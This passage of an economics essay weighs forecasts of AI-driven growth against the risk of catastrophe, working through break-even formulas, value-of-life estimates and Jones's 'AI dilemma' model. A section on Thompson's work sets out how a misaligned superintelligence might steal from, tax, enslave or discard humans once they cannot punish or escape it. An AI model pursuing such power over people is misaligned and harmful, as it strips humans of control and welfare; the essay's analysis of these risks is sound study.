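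The pandemic is weak evidence that extra office work can replace physical work such as nursing or construction, because it showed only that many office workers could do their jobs from home. Barnett accepts that this explanation is possible, but argues that it would simply mean AI could take over more jobs. Comparing education levels has a similar weakness, since surgeons have degrees and telephone salespeople often do not. When σ is above 1, the production function allows output to keep growing even if all physical work stops. That cannot be true of a whole economy, though a high σ might still describe moderate changes. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* notes another assumption, that the tasks people can do remotely are largely the ones AI can automate. The low estimate, a doubling of the US economy, is easier to defend and would still be an enormous gain.

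### What AI does at present

Tests of AI on office work can be a misleading guide to how much of that work AI could take over. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* compares two 2025 tests of remote work that reached very different conclusions, and warns that success on self-contained tasks may not carry over to real workplaces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar warning about its own tests, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so AI that can do the task as well as a new employee may not do it as well as an experienced one.

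Data on actual use avoid some of these problems. One in five US workers say that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor, according to an August 2026 report by Epoch AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses records of how people work with Anthropic's Claude to estimate that AI affects 22% of task time in management, professional, sales and office jobs, 1% in all other jobs and 14% overall. It also estimates that people use AI for only about a tenth of the affected work. Together, these estimates imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026.

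These figures are probably low. They cover one company's product, give half weight to cases where AI only assists, and use data from late 2025. They also measure how much AI is used, and many firms have been slow to adopt what it can already do. The 1% for other jobs comes from chatbot conversations, so it is poor evidence about what machines can physically do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey by Karger and colleagues, also asked which of several scenarios would best match the world in 2030. The 69 economists gave an average chance of 47% to moderate progress, in which robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks, while AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. Software is well ahead of robots in that scenario, much as in Barnett's estimate. The economists gave 14% to rapid progress, in which robots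 do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has moved quickly since.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI could do all the work software now does, in unlimited amounts and at no cost, output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, and by less with σ = 0.3. If AI could do the same for all mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under a fifth with σ = 0.3.

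History gives this argument some support. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones observes that automation has continued for 150 years, through electricity, engines and the internet, while US income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. Computers are everywhere, but they account for only a few per cent of national income because their prices fell so fast. As a task gets cheaper, its share of the economy shrinks, and further improvements to it matter less.

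Past automation still mattered a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines grew at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of task. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks, and improving them only at their old tasks would have brought little. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

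The data behind these figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, a step they describe as "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the second simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but it marks the point where the last weak link disappears and nothing in the model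 slows growth any more.

These results come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and have already changed. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July critique, growth in the fastest scenario now reaches 13% by 2040. The critic expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the dispute mainly to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and AI researchers often do not.

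AGI, defined as a machine that can do all human work, would remove every weak link of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe, because no task would remain that only people can do. Their model is most useful for the years before AGI, or for a system that can do nearly all human work. After AGI, bottlenecks other than human skill could still hold growth back for years. These include chips, energy, land, legal permission, and experiments that take time no matter who runs them. But machines could help relieve many of them, for example by building power stations, which is why the economy in Restrepo's model keeps growing.

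### Growth forecasts side by side

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, and much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu, who models near-term AI rather than AGI, expects it to add about 1% to US output over ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* contrasts his view, which it summarises as less than 2%, with forecasts of more than 30% a year. Cunningham (2025) lists other low forecasts, including an OECD forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

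The high forecasts come from models in which AI can replace human workers entirely. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) explains that they define explosive growth as 30% a year, enough to double the world economy in less than three years. In ordinary growth models, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller returns. But if AI systems are workers too, a society can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output that can be used to build the next batch.

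Research by AI strengthens this loop. Suppose that, because of diminishing returns, doubling the number of machines and AI workers raises output by a factor of only 2^0.68, or about 1.6. If the extra research also raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, output exactly doubles. With the same productivity gain, any first exponent above 0.68 makes output more than double, and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu can therefore accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still predict explosive growth.

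The foundation's article expresses doubt that the figure of 0.32 would hold with a vast number of AI researchers. The objection is fair because the figure comes from an economy in which all researchers were human. The article also argues that people would run out of time and desire to consume so much. That may be true eventually, but it is less convincing for the first tenfold rise, because billions of people could consume far more before they lived as well as a prosperous American does now.

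Korinek and colleagues put weaker and stronger AI into a single model, which makes the role of these assumptions easier to see. All their scenarios run to 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robotics. In the table, their figures for AI use are the percentage of all work that people or firms do with AI.

| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Takes over a limited set of tasks within ten years | About 1% more output in total |
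| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% of work by 2030 | Output 1.6% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% of work by 2030 | Output 8.3% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% of work by 2030 | Output 32% higher in 2030, growing 15% a year |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Rapid progress by 2030 | Growth of 3.5% a year up to 2050 |
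| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | All machines improve as computers have | Growth of almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Barnett for Epoch AI | All remote work | Growth of 7% to over 25% a year for a decade |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | All work, including research | Growth of 30% a year or more |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ most clearly in whether they assume that some essential work will remain that only people can do. If such work remains, output eventually depends on how fast people improve at it; otherwise, output can grow as fast as society builds machines. Ruan adds that forecasters disagree about how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise around it.

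The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the surveyed economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress was 1% to 7%, well below the 15% that Korinek and colleagues get from less capable AI. Their reasons for caution included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and war. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none has done so before. Some also listed social collapse and threats to human survival among the possible outcomes of rapid progress.

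Bottlenecks delay the economic gains from AI more than they delay its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that faster growth requires machines to improve almost every step of production, whereas disrupting a single step can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would, by his estimate, add little to output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

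## Whether the gain is worthless if humanity is destroyed

Someone can accept premise 2, that the gain has value only to people who live to enjoy it, and still reject premise 4, that no gain can make up for the chance of catastrophe.

A standard formula in welfare economics shows why. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, gives the value of the future as

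W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing that people get from it, ρ is the discount rate, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The integral adds up wellbeing over all future time. Once S_t is 0, every later term is 0 as well, however much the machines could have produced. But E stands for expected value, so a rich future in which people survive still counts in proportion to its probability.

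### The break-even formula

Suppose that building AGI leads to catastrophe with probability p and otherwise produces a gain G. Let L be the value of everything people would lose in the catastrophe, compared with a world without AGI. The expected value of building it is

(1 − p)G − pL

which is above zero only if

p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The formula already includes premise 2, because it counts the gain only in futures without a catastrophe. If L equals G, the break-even risk is 50%, and if L is 99 times G, it is 1%.

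The table uses Russell's $14 quadrillion for G and tries several values of L.

| What people would lose | L, in quadrillions of dollars | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| World income at its 2025 level | 2.4 | 86% |
| 8.2 billion lives at $2 million each | 16 | 46% |
| 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each | 82 | 15% |
| 8.2 billion lives at $100 million each | 820 | 1.7% |
| 8.2 billion lives at $1 billion each | 8,200 | 0.17% |

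None of these rows includes future generations. Counting them would raise L and so lower the break-even risk. A smaller gain would also lower it. If output grows more slowly and G is only $3 quadrillion, the break-even risk with lives priced at $10 million each is 3.5% instead of 15%.

### Counting only lost income

World output at its 2025 level is worth about $2.4 quadrillion at a discount rate of 5%. If that were all humanity stood to lose, it should accept an almost six-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for the gain from AGI. That conclusion is absurd because the calculation includes only the average person's output, $14,400 a year with a present value of about $290,000, and no value for being alive.

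Governments used to value lives in much the same way. The "gross output" method, which dominated until the 1970s, measures a death by what the person would have contributed to society (Greaves 2014, *The social disvalue of premature deaths*). Under this method, a retired person's early death costs nothing (Loomes and Sugden 2022, *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*). The method also ignores the victim's own interest in living. At best it measures what survivors lose, so it cannot measure the harm of extinction, which leaves no survivors.

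### The value of a statistical life

Most economists now base the value of a life on what people will pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Feldman's *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* (1997) gave $1 million to $10 million as the range that empirical studies supported, though he distrusted those studies.

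Multiplying $10 million by 8.2 billion people gives $82 quadrillion and a break-even risk of about 15%. The 15% figure is unreliable, although it sounds more reasonable than 86%.

One difficulty is that the value of a statistical life depends on income. *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome, 2024) recounts that a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggested it was roughly proportional to national income. This implied that an American life was worth about 20 Indian lives, and the governments of several poor countries objected strongly. People in poor countries pay less for safety because they have less money, and each dollar matters more to them. Using one figure for everybody avoids valuing poor people's lives less, but G then needs a similar correction, since most of Russell's gain would go to people who are poor now.

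The size of the risk matters even more. Suppose that money is useless to a dead person, that someone values her life at $10 million, and that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. The payment c that would just persuade her to accept a risk p of immediate death is

c = $10 million × p / (1 − p)

She needs $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about $1.1 million for a 10% risk, $10 million for 50%, and $990 million for 99%. No sum is enough if death is certain. Broome (2022) explains in *How to value a person's life* that the payment has to grow faster than the risk because she becomes less likely to be alive to spend it.

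This rearranges the break-even formula for one person, so the 15% figure already allows for the effect. An equal share of $14 quadrillion is about $1.7 million, and 15% is the highest risk of death this woman would accept for that amount. She would also play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, for $2 million. Many people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would refuse to do that, partly because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. The value of a statistical life describes people's choices about small changes in risk, and a one-in-seven chance of death is far outside that range.

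Feldman illustrates how large the gap can be with a person who spends $25,000 a year and whose statistical life is worth $5 million. This person would need an extra $67.5 million in his estate to be indifferent between living and dying. That sum is finite only because he cares about his heirs, and human extinction would leave him without any.

### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome thinks pricing risks instead of deaths is a mistake in principle. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) starts from a common definition of the value of a loss as the smallest payment that would fully compensate the person who suffers it. No finite payment compensates someone for immediate death, so any project that kills a person appears to have an infinite cost. Economists avoided this result by asking people about the risk before anyone knew who would die.

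Broome objects that judging a project by the payment people would accept for a small risk of death exploits their ignorance of who will die. Suppose a computer has put the names of a project's future victims in a sealed box. While the box is shut, everyone accepts a modest payment, and the project passes. If someone opens the box, the victims refuse any sum, and the project fails. The method would even favour a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person.

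Extinction differs from these cases because either everyone dies or nobody does, so there is no list of names and no particular person is sacrificed for the others. But part of the objection still applies. Further research might reveal whether a given AI design is dangerous, and a developer who went ahead without it would resemble a government that prefers to leave the box shut.

The economist Michael Jones-Lee, who developed the first formal theory of the value of a statistical life, replied to Broome in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean* (1979). Loomes and Sugden describe his theory as measuring what people want beforehand and supplying only part of the information that a public decision requires. That is a reasonable defence of using the theory for road safety, but it does not justify multiplying the result by the population of the Earth.

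Broome's argument does not establish premise 4 either. He denies that a single death could outweigh every other consideration, and he does not claim that life is infinitely valuable. He compares money to roses. No number of roses would compensate someone for a major loss, but this only shows that roses are a poor measure of large losses. In his 2022 lecture he holds that the badness of a risk is the badness of the outcome multiplied by its probability. This product is the term pL in the break-even formula, with L measured in wellbeing instead of dollars.

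### Posner's price for extinction

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis could help governments deal with disasters that might end civilisation, and he estimated the cost of human extinction in dollars. According to a review of the book, Parson (2007), *The Big One*, he counted 6 billion deaths for an asteroid that killed everyone, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. For a smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity, he valued each life at $2 million. That total was $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction.

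Posner's estimate of L, the loss from human extinction, is only $600 trillion because he sharply cut the value of a life when the probability of death was below one in a million, partly on the grounds that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds this unpersuasive and notes that people often overestimate tiny risks if they are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. With L at $600 trillion, the break-even risk for AGI would be 96%. But almost nobody who worries about AGI puts the risk below one in a million, so by Posner's own rule each life should count at $2 million. That raises L to $24 quadrillion and lowers the break-even risk to 37%.

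Posner did not make this calculation, because he set superintelligent machines aside on the grounds that they needed decades of scientific advances. His closest case is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which some people feared might turn the Earth into a small ball of extremely dense matter. Leaving out this danger, he put the collider's net benefit at $400 million. With a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, the expected cost of destroying the Earth was $500 million, so the collider was not worth running. Parson shows that a risk estimate from the European laboratory CERN, 1 in 500 million a year, lowers the expected cost to $10 million, which makes the collider worth running.

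He concludes that arithmetic is unlikely to settle such decisions, which depend more on whether people value prudence above expanding human knowledge and power. That seems right for the collider, where both the benefit and the probability were guesses. For AGI, the break-even formula is still a useful consistency check. Anyone who accepts a 10% risk for $14 quadrillion implicitly values everything humanity would lose at no more than $126 quadrillion, and should be willing to defend that figure.

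### Whether survival comes before everything else

There is a good case for giving survival very high priority, because every other good depends on it and its loss can't be undone. Leigh observes in the Australian Treasury lecture that most of economics, by contrast, concerns mistakes from which people can recover. Governments can repeal a bad policy, and a country can rebuild after a war.

Posner adds what he calls a modest version of the precautionary principle. According to Parson, he argues that consuming more than people in rich countries already do would improve human welfare very little, so such gains are unlikely to justify an increase in catastrophic risk. This argument applies less to Russell's estimate, because Russell's gain consists largely of bringing everyone else up to roughly the level of rich countries. It applies more to taking further risks after they reach it.

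Absolute priority is much harder to defend. Greaves finds that always preferring the option that saves more lives, whatever it costs, leads to absurd results in public decisions. A government that followed this rule would have to keep spending on road safety and hospitals as long as another dollar could prevent a death, even if it had nothing left for schools.

People do not treat their own lives this way either. They drive to see friends and ski for fun. Feldman notes that some climbers pay $60,000 for a guided attempt on Everest. He puts their risk of death at about 20%, which would imply that they value their lives at minus $300,000. The 20% looks too high, but some people do pay to take serious risks.

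A defender of absolute priority could reply that skiing accidents and road deaths leave other people alive to carry on. This important difference is a reason to value humanity at more than the sum of its members' lives, but it does not make the value infinite. If L were infinite, the break-even risk would be zero, and a collider with a 1 in 500 million chance of destroying the Earth would be forbidden no matter how much scientists might learn from it. With an infinite L, people could even be obliged to build AGI, if it reduced the risk of extinction from pandemics and asteroids by more than the risk it added.

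Many prominent people who worry about extinction from AI want preventing it to be a priority, but not an absolute one. Russell quotes a 2023 statement, which he signed along with other leading researchers and the heads of AI companies, that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments take those dangers seriously without giving up everything else to prevent them.

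Premise 4 is more plausible if L is finite but very large. For the break-even risk to be 1%, L has to be 99 times $14 quadrillion, or about $169 million for each person alive. On the same simple assumptions, anyone who would refuse $1.7 million to take a 1% chance of immediate death values their own life at least that highly. Many financially comfortable people would refuse, but someone living on a few dollars a day might accept, because the money would transform their life and their children's lives.

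### People who never agreed to the risk

Unlike people who climb Everest, the 8.2 billion people who would bear the risk from AGI have not chosen it, and many of them might gain little. Someone who values her life at $10 million and expects to gain $100,000 from AGI has a break-even risk of about 1%. For a shareholder who values his life equally and expects to gain $100 million, it is about 91%. If the real risk is 5%, building AGI is a good bet for the shareholder but a bad one for the first person. The expected gain for humanity as a whole can therefore be positive even when the expected result for most people is a loss.

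Broome regards the compensation test as valid only when the people who gain actually pay the people who lose. Sharing the gain widely would help meet this condition, but the payment would have to come before the outcome was known, since nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction.

He treats fairness as separate from how good or bad an outcome is. In his 2022 lecture he accepts that spreading a risk of death over many people is fairer than concentrating it on one. By that standard the risk of extinction is unusually fair, because it falls on everyone, including the developers. But the unfairness lies in who receives the gain and who makes the decision.

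Consent also requires information. In another of Broome's examples, a government wants to close the only clinic that treats a fatal disease. It knows from laboratory tests who has the disease but has not told them, so they accept the closure in exchange for a small payment. Public agreement to AGI would mean just as little if developers privately thought the risk was much higher than they admitted.

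Requiring everybody's consent would go too far, because one person could then block any road or power station. Refusing to build AGI also affects people who did not agree to the refusal, such as a patient whose disease AGI might have cured. Instead of seeking each person's consent, societies usually let an accountable government decide under public rules. Russell points to aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where providers must show that a product meets safety criteria before they can sell or use it. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that future generations cannot vote, bargain or sue.

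### AI successors

Some people question whether the end of humanity would be a total loss. If AI systems outlived humans and had good lives, the future would still have some value. Subtracting the value of those lives from L in the break-even formula would raise the highest risk worth taking.

This requires AI systems that can have good or bad lives, and the ability to do human work does not show that they can. Russell excludes sentience from his definition of AGI and says AI research offers little insight into it. A machine could therefore run a hospital or design a bridge without having any experiences. Even if AI systems were conscious, one that had destroyed humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal would not necessarily create happy successors.

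Successors might replace some of the value of future human generations, but they would not compensate people alive today for being killed. The 15% figure counts only people alive today, so the existence of successors changes it only for someone who rejects person-affecting views and thinks that new lives can offset the killing of existing people.

A gradual change is harder to judge, because it need not kill anyone. The economist David Friedman suggested that scientific progress might turn humans into more or less immortal "near-gods". Posner doubted that this would be much of a benefit, and thought it might count as extinction, because a near-god would be so unlike a person. He noted that people think of early hominids as extinct, rather than as having become modern humans. But the comparison also suggests that extinction in this sense need not be a disaster, since few people regret that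 modern humans replaced early hominids.

### Why a misaligned superintelligence might spare people

The other challenge to total loss is that a superintelligence might trade with humans even if it gave no weight to their welfare. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes that such a system wants resources that people own, such as zinc, and can either buy or steal them. If people can punish theft at a lower cost than the harm the theft does, their threat to punish it is credible and the system buys.

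Thompson then makes the system too powerful to punish. If rival superintelligences exist, people may be able to move some of their production to one that takes less. If there are no rivals and no escape, the system still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. It can take S once and then only s a year from a ruined population, or it can take a moderate amount, T, every year. It prefers the steady income if

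δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, its discount factor, is the value it places today on one unit of zinc a year from now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the system taxes people instead of ruining them when δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers recommend, could make a powerful system more destructive.

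In Thompson's harshest case, the system has only one opportunity to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the system values future zinc enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor escape it, and the system is impatient.

All of this holds only if the system values human output, which it might not if it could do the same work itself with fewer resources. Thompson replies that even a system that is better at everything gains by leaving simple tasks to humans and using its own capacity for harder ones. But this argument from comparative advantage takes the existence of humans as given. People need land, food and energy, and if machines could produce more with those resources than people do, a system that cared only about output would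 do better without people. It might also see them as a threat because they could punish it or build a rival.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient system, which would have little reason to steal but might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humanity could bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what people could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

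In these models, people may also survive but fare badly. The system may tax them indefinitely, or enslave them and keep them healthy because healthy slaves produce more. Such a permanent loss of control would still be a catastrophe as defined here, even if nobody died. Suppose that half of all catastrophes end in extinction and the other half cause half as much loss as extinction would. If each life is valued at $10 million, the average loss falls from $82 quadrillion to $61.5 quadrillion, and the break-even risk rises from about 15% to about 19%.

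## How much risk faster growth could justify

The break-even formula, p < G / (G + L), counts every extra dollar of gain equally, although an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) corrects for this by measuring the gain and the loss in utility, the benefit people get from consumption. The paper is the source of the one-in-three gamble in the SIEPR article. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and does not claim to settle whether AI development should stop. He wants to find out which assumptions the answer depends on.

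### A rule for when to stop

Jones imagines an AI that people can run for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g a year, but there is also a probability δ (delta) each year that it ends humanity. If c₀ is consumption today, then after T years

c = c₀ e^(gT) and S = e^(−δT)

where c is the new level of consumption, S is the probability that humanity is still alive, and e is about 2.718. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume c for ever. A single planner chooses T to make S × u(c) as large as possible, where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c. Being dead has a utility of zero.

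Suppose the AI has been running for a while and the planner considers one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c). The benefit is gc dollars of extra consumption, each worth u′(c), the utility of one more dollar. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ u(c) < g c u′(c)

or, after dividing both sides by δ c u′(c),

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c u′(c))

The planner should stop the AI when v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this threshold, because they multiply the loss and the gain by the same factor.

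Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American today. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times consumption per person, which is about $40,000. He sets g at 10%, five times the usual US growth rate, and δ at 1%. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from about six today.

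How long that takes depends on gamma (γ), the number for how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

He sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With γ = 1 (log utility), v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%.

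| Gamma | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of use | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8√c − 2 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones gives the results for 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 follows from the same formulas.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never start the AI, for any value of gamma in the table. At δ = 1.5%, a planner with log utility would run the AI for less than seven years and accept a risk of about 10%. Nobody can measure δ to within half a percentage point, so the one-in-three figure is unreliable even if log utility is right.

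The ratio is just as sensitive to growth. If bottlenecks held growth to 5% a year while δ stayed at 1%, g/δ would again be 5 and the best choice would be to leave the AI off. This is a real possibility if, as Jones argues in his later work on weak links, bottlenecks delay the growth from AI but may bring its dangers forward. The simple model also assumes that nothing grows without AI. Houlden's extension of the model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which shortens the best period of use and in some cases reduces it to zero.

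### Why unlimited wealth justifies so little

With γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 6.9 if consumption rises tenfold, and it never exceeds 7, however rich people become. Utility has such a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. An average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that consumption could provide, so risking extinction for faster growth means risking those six-sevenths to gain at most the remaining seventh.

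An immediate tenfold rise in consumption, which Russell imagines for the whole world, would justify a risk of 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%, for this person. The figure is 28% with log utility and 8% with γ = 3. All three are too high if the economy would have grown anyway, since people would then get part of the gain without taking the risk.

Jones allows for ordinary growth in a second model, in which the planner either adopts AI for good or never does. Adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. The break-even risk is

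p* = 1 − U₀ / U_AI

where U₀ is the total discounted utility of a future without AI and U_AI is the total for a future in which people adopt it and survive. With γ = 2, each total is

U = 7/d − 1/(d + g)

where g is the growth rate of consumption and d is the effective discount rate. Jones sets d at 2%, of which half is the yearly death rate and half is the planner's impatience minus the birth rate. A death rate of 1% a year means a life expectancy of 100. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

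| Future, with γ = 2 | d | g | U | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 2% | 325 | – |
| Fast growth | 2% | 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 2% | infinite | 350 | 7.1% |
| Fast growth, half the death rate | 1.5% | 10% | 458 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 1.5% | infinite | 467 | 30.4% |

Jones represents a "singularity", the idea that AI could make growth accelerate without limit, as infinite consumption. Infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, hardly more than the risk justified by 10% annual growth. With γ = 3, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 2.6% and 10% growth justifies 1.9%. In the SIEPR article, Jones writes that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity".

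Log utility, by contrast, has no upper limit. Under it, fast growth justifies a risk of about 35%, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. Infinite consumption is impossible, so that conclusion doesn't matter in practice, but it shows that under log utility an enormous gain can outweigh almost any danger.

### Longer lives and lower discounting

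The last two rows of the table have by far the highest break-even risks, and they differ from the others only in the death rate. Jones supposes that an AI able to speed up growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. This would cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year and double life expectancy to 200 years. With γ = 3, the break-even risk rises from 1.9% to 26.5%, almost as high as with γ = 2.

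Gamma matters so little here because extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. In the model, the 150th year of life is as good to live through as the 50th. Jones also says that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chances of being alive. The summary of his lecture for Markus' Academy (2023) describes the choice as "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption.

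Halving the death rate lowers d from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of utility worth a third more. For longer lives alone, a planner would therefore accept a risk of up to 25%, because three-quarters of four-thirds is one. Faster growth adds the remaining few percentage points. Lives become twice as long, but the total rises by only a third because most of the extra years are far in the future and the planner discounts them.

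Caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious if AI does not extend life, and less cautious if it does. In the case without life extension, when Jones lowers the discount rate d from 2% to 0.55%, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. The risk approaches zero as d does, because extinction would destroy a very long future in which ordinary growth would eventually have made people rich anyway.

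If AI does halve the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the break-even risk to about 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a steady stream of utility is worth 11 times as much with AI, and the break-even risk is 1 − 1/11.

This result deserves little weight, because it comes from dividing one very small number by another. The calculation also assumes that the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever, and much of the gain comes from additional people instead of longer lives. Jones tests whether this matters by considering a world in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the total amount of life, which justifies a risk of up to 50%. That is far below 91% but still very high, and Jones concludes that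 population growth is not essential to the result.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) notes that acceptable risk in Jones's model rises linearly with the population growth that AI brings, so enough growth would push it past 100%, which is impossible. If AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the break-even risk would be 52%. Counting each additional person for less than the one before lowers it to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the value of extra people falls. The 36% figure is based on a starting population of one person, which makes growth look far more valuable than it would in a world of billions. Still, the range shows that the mortality result depends partly on one's view of whether creating more people makes the world better.

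An AGI might not halve death rates, and people might be able to halve them without one. Jones assumes that AGI would halve them to see what follows. If the assumption is right, health is a much stronger reason than wealth to accept risk. Nick Bostrom has built his own model around life expectancy.

### Is gamma 1, 2 or 3?

Suppose a coin toss will either double someone's consumption for life or cut it permanently. A person with γ = 1 would take the bet if the cut were less than half. With γ = 2 the limit is a third, and with γ = 3 it is about a quarter. Many people would probably refuse to stake a third of their standard of living on a coin toss, which suggests a γ of 2 or more, though answers to imaginary bets are weak evidence.

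Economists usually estimate gamma from people's behavior, such as how they spread their spending over time. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider values from 0.7 to 2, which they believe comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. They use 1.5 as their main value because most of the studies they cite find a gamma above 1. Harsimony also puts measured gamma at about 1.5. Jones's value of 3 is above Growiec and Prettner's range, though he points out that much of economics assumes a gamma greater than 1.

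With γ = 1.5, Jones's second model gives a break-even risk of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, if death rates stay the same. Values of γ between 1 and 2 all have some support, so the break-even risk for fast growth could be from about 5% to 35%.

Growiec and Prettner raise a larger doubt, which even a precise estimate would not resolve. They warn that these calculations use one number for both how individuals smooth their spending over the years and how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. Nobody has shown that the same number fits both. The estimates also come from people whose consumption changed by modest amounts, so they are weak evidence of how much better life would be at 55 times the present standard of living.

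### Why poorer people might accept more risk

Since v(c) rises with consumption, the model implies that richer people should be more cautious. When δ = 2%, an average American should refuse to start the AI. With γ = 2, only people who consume less than about $34,000 a year would gain from running it for at least a short time. With log utility, the cut-off is about $15,000.

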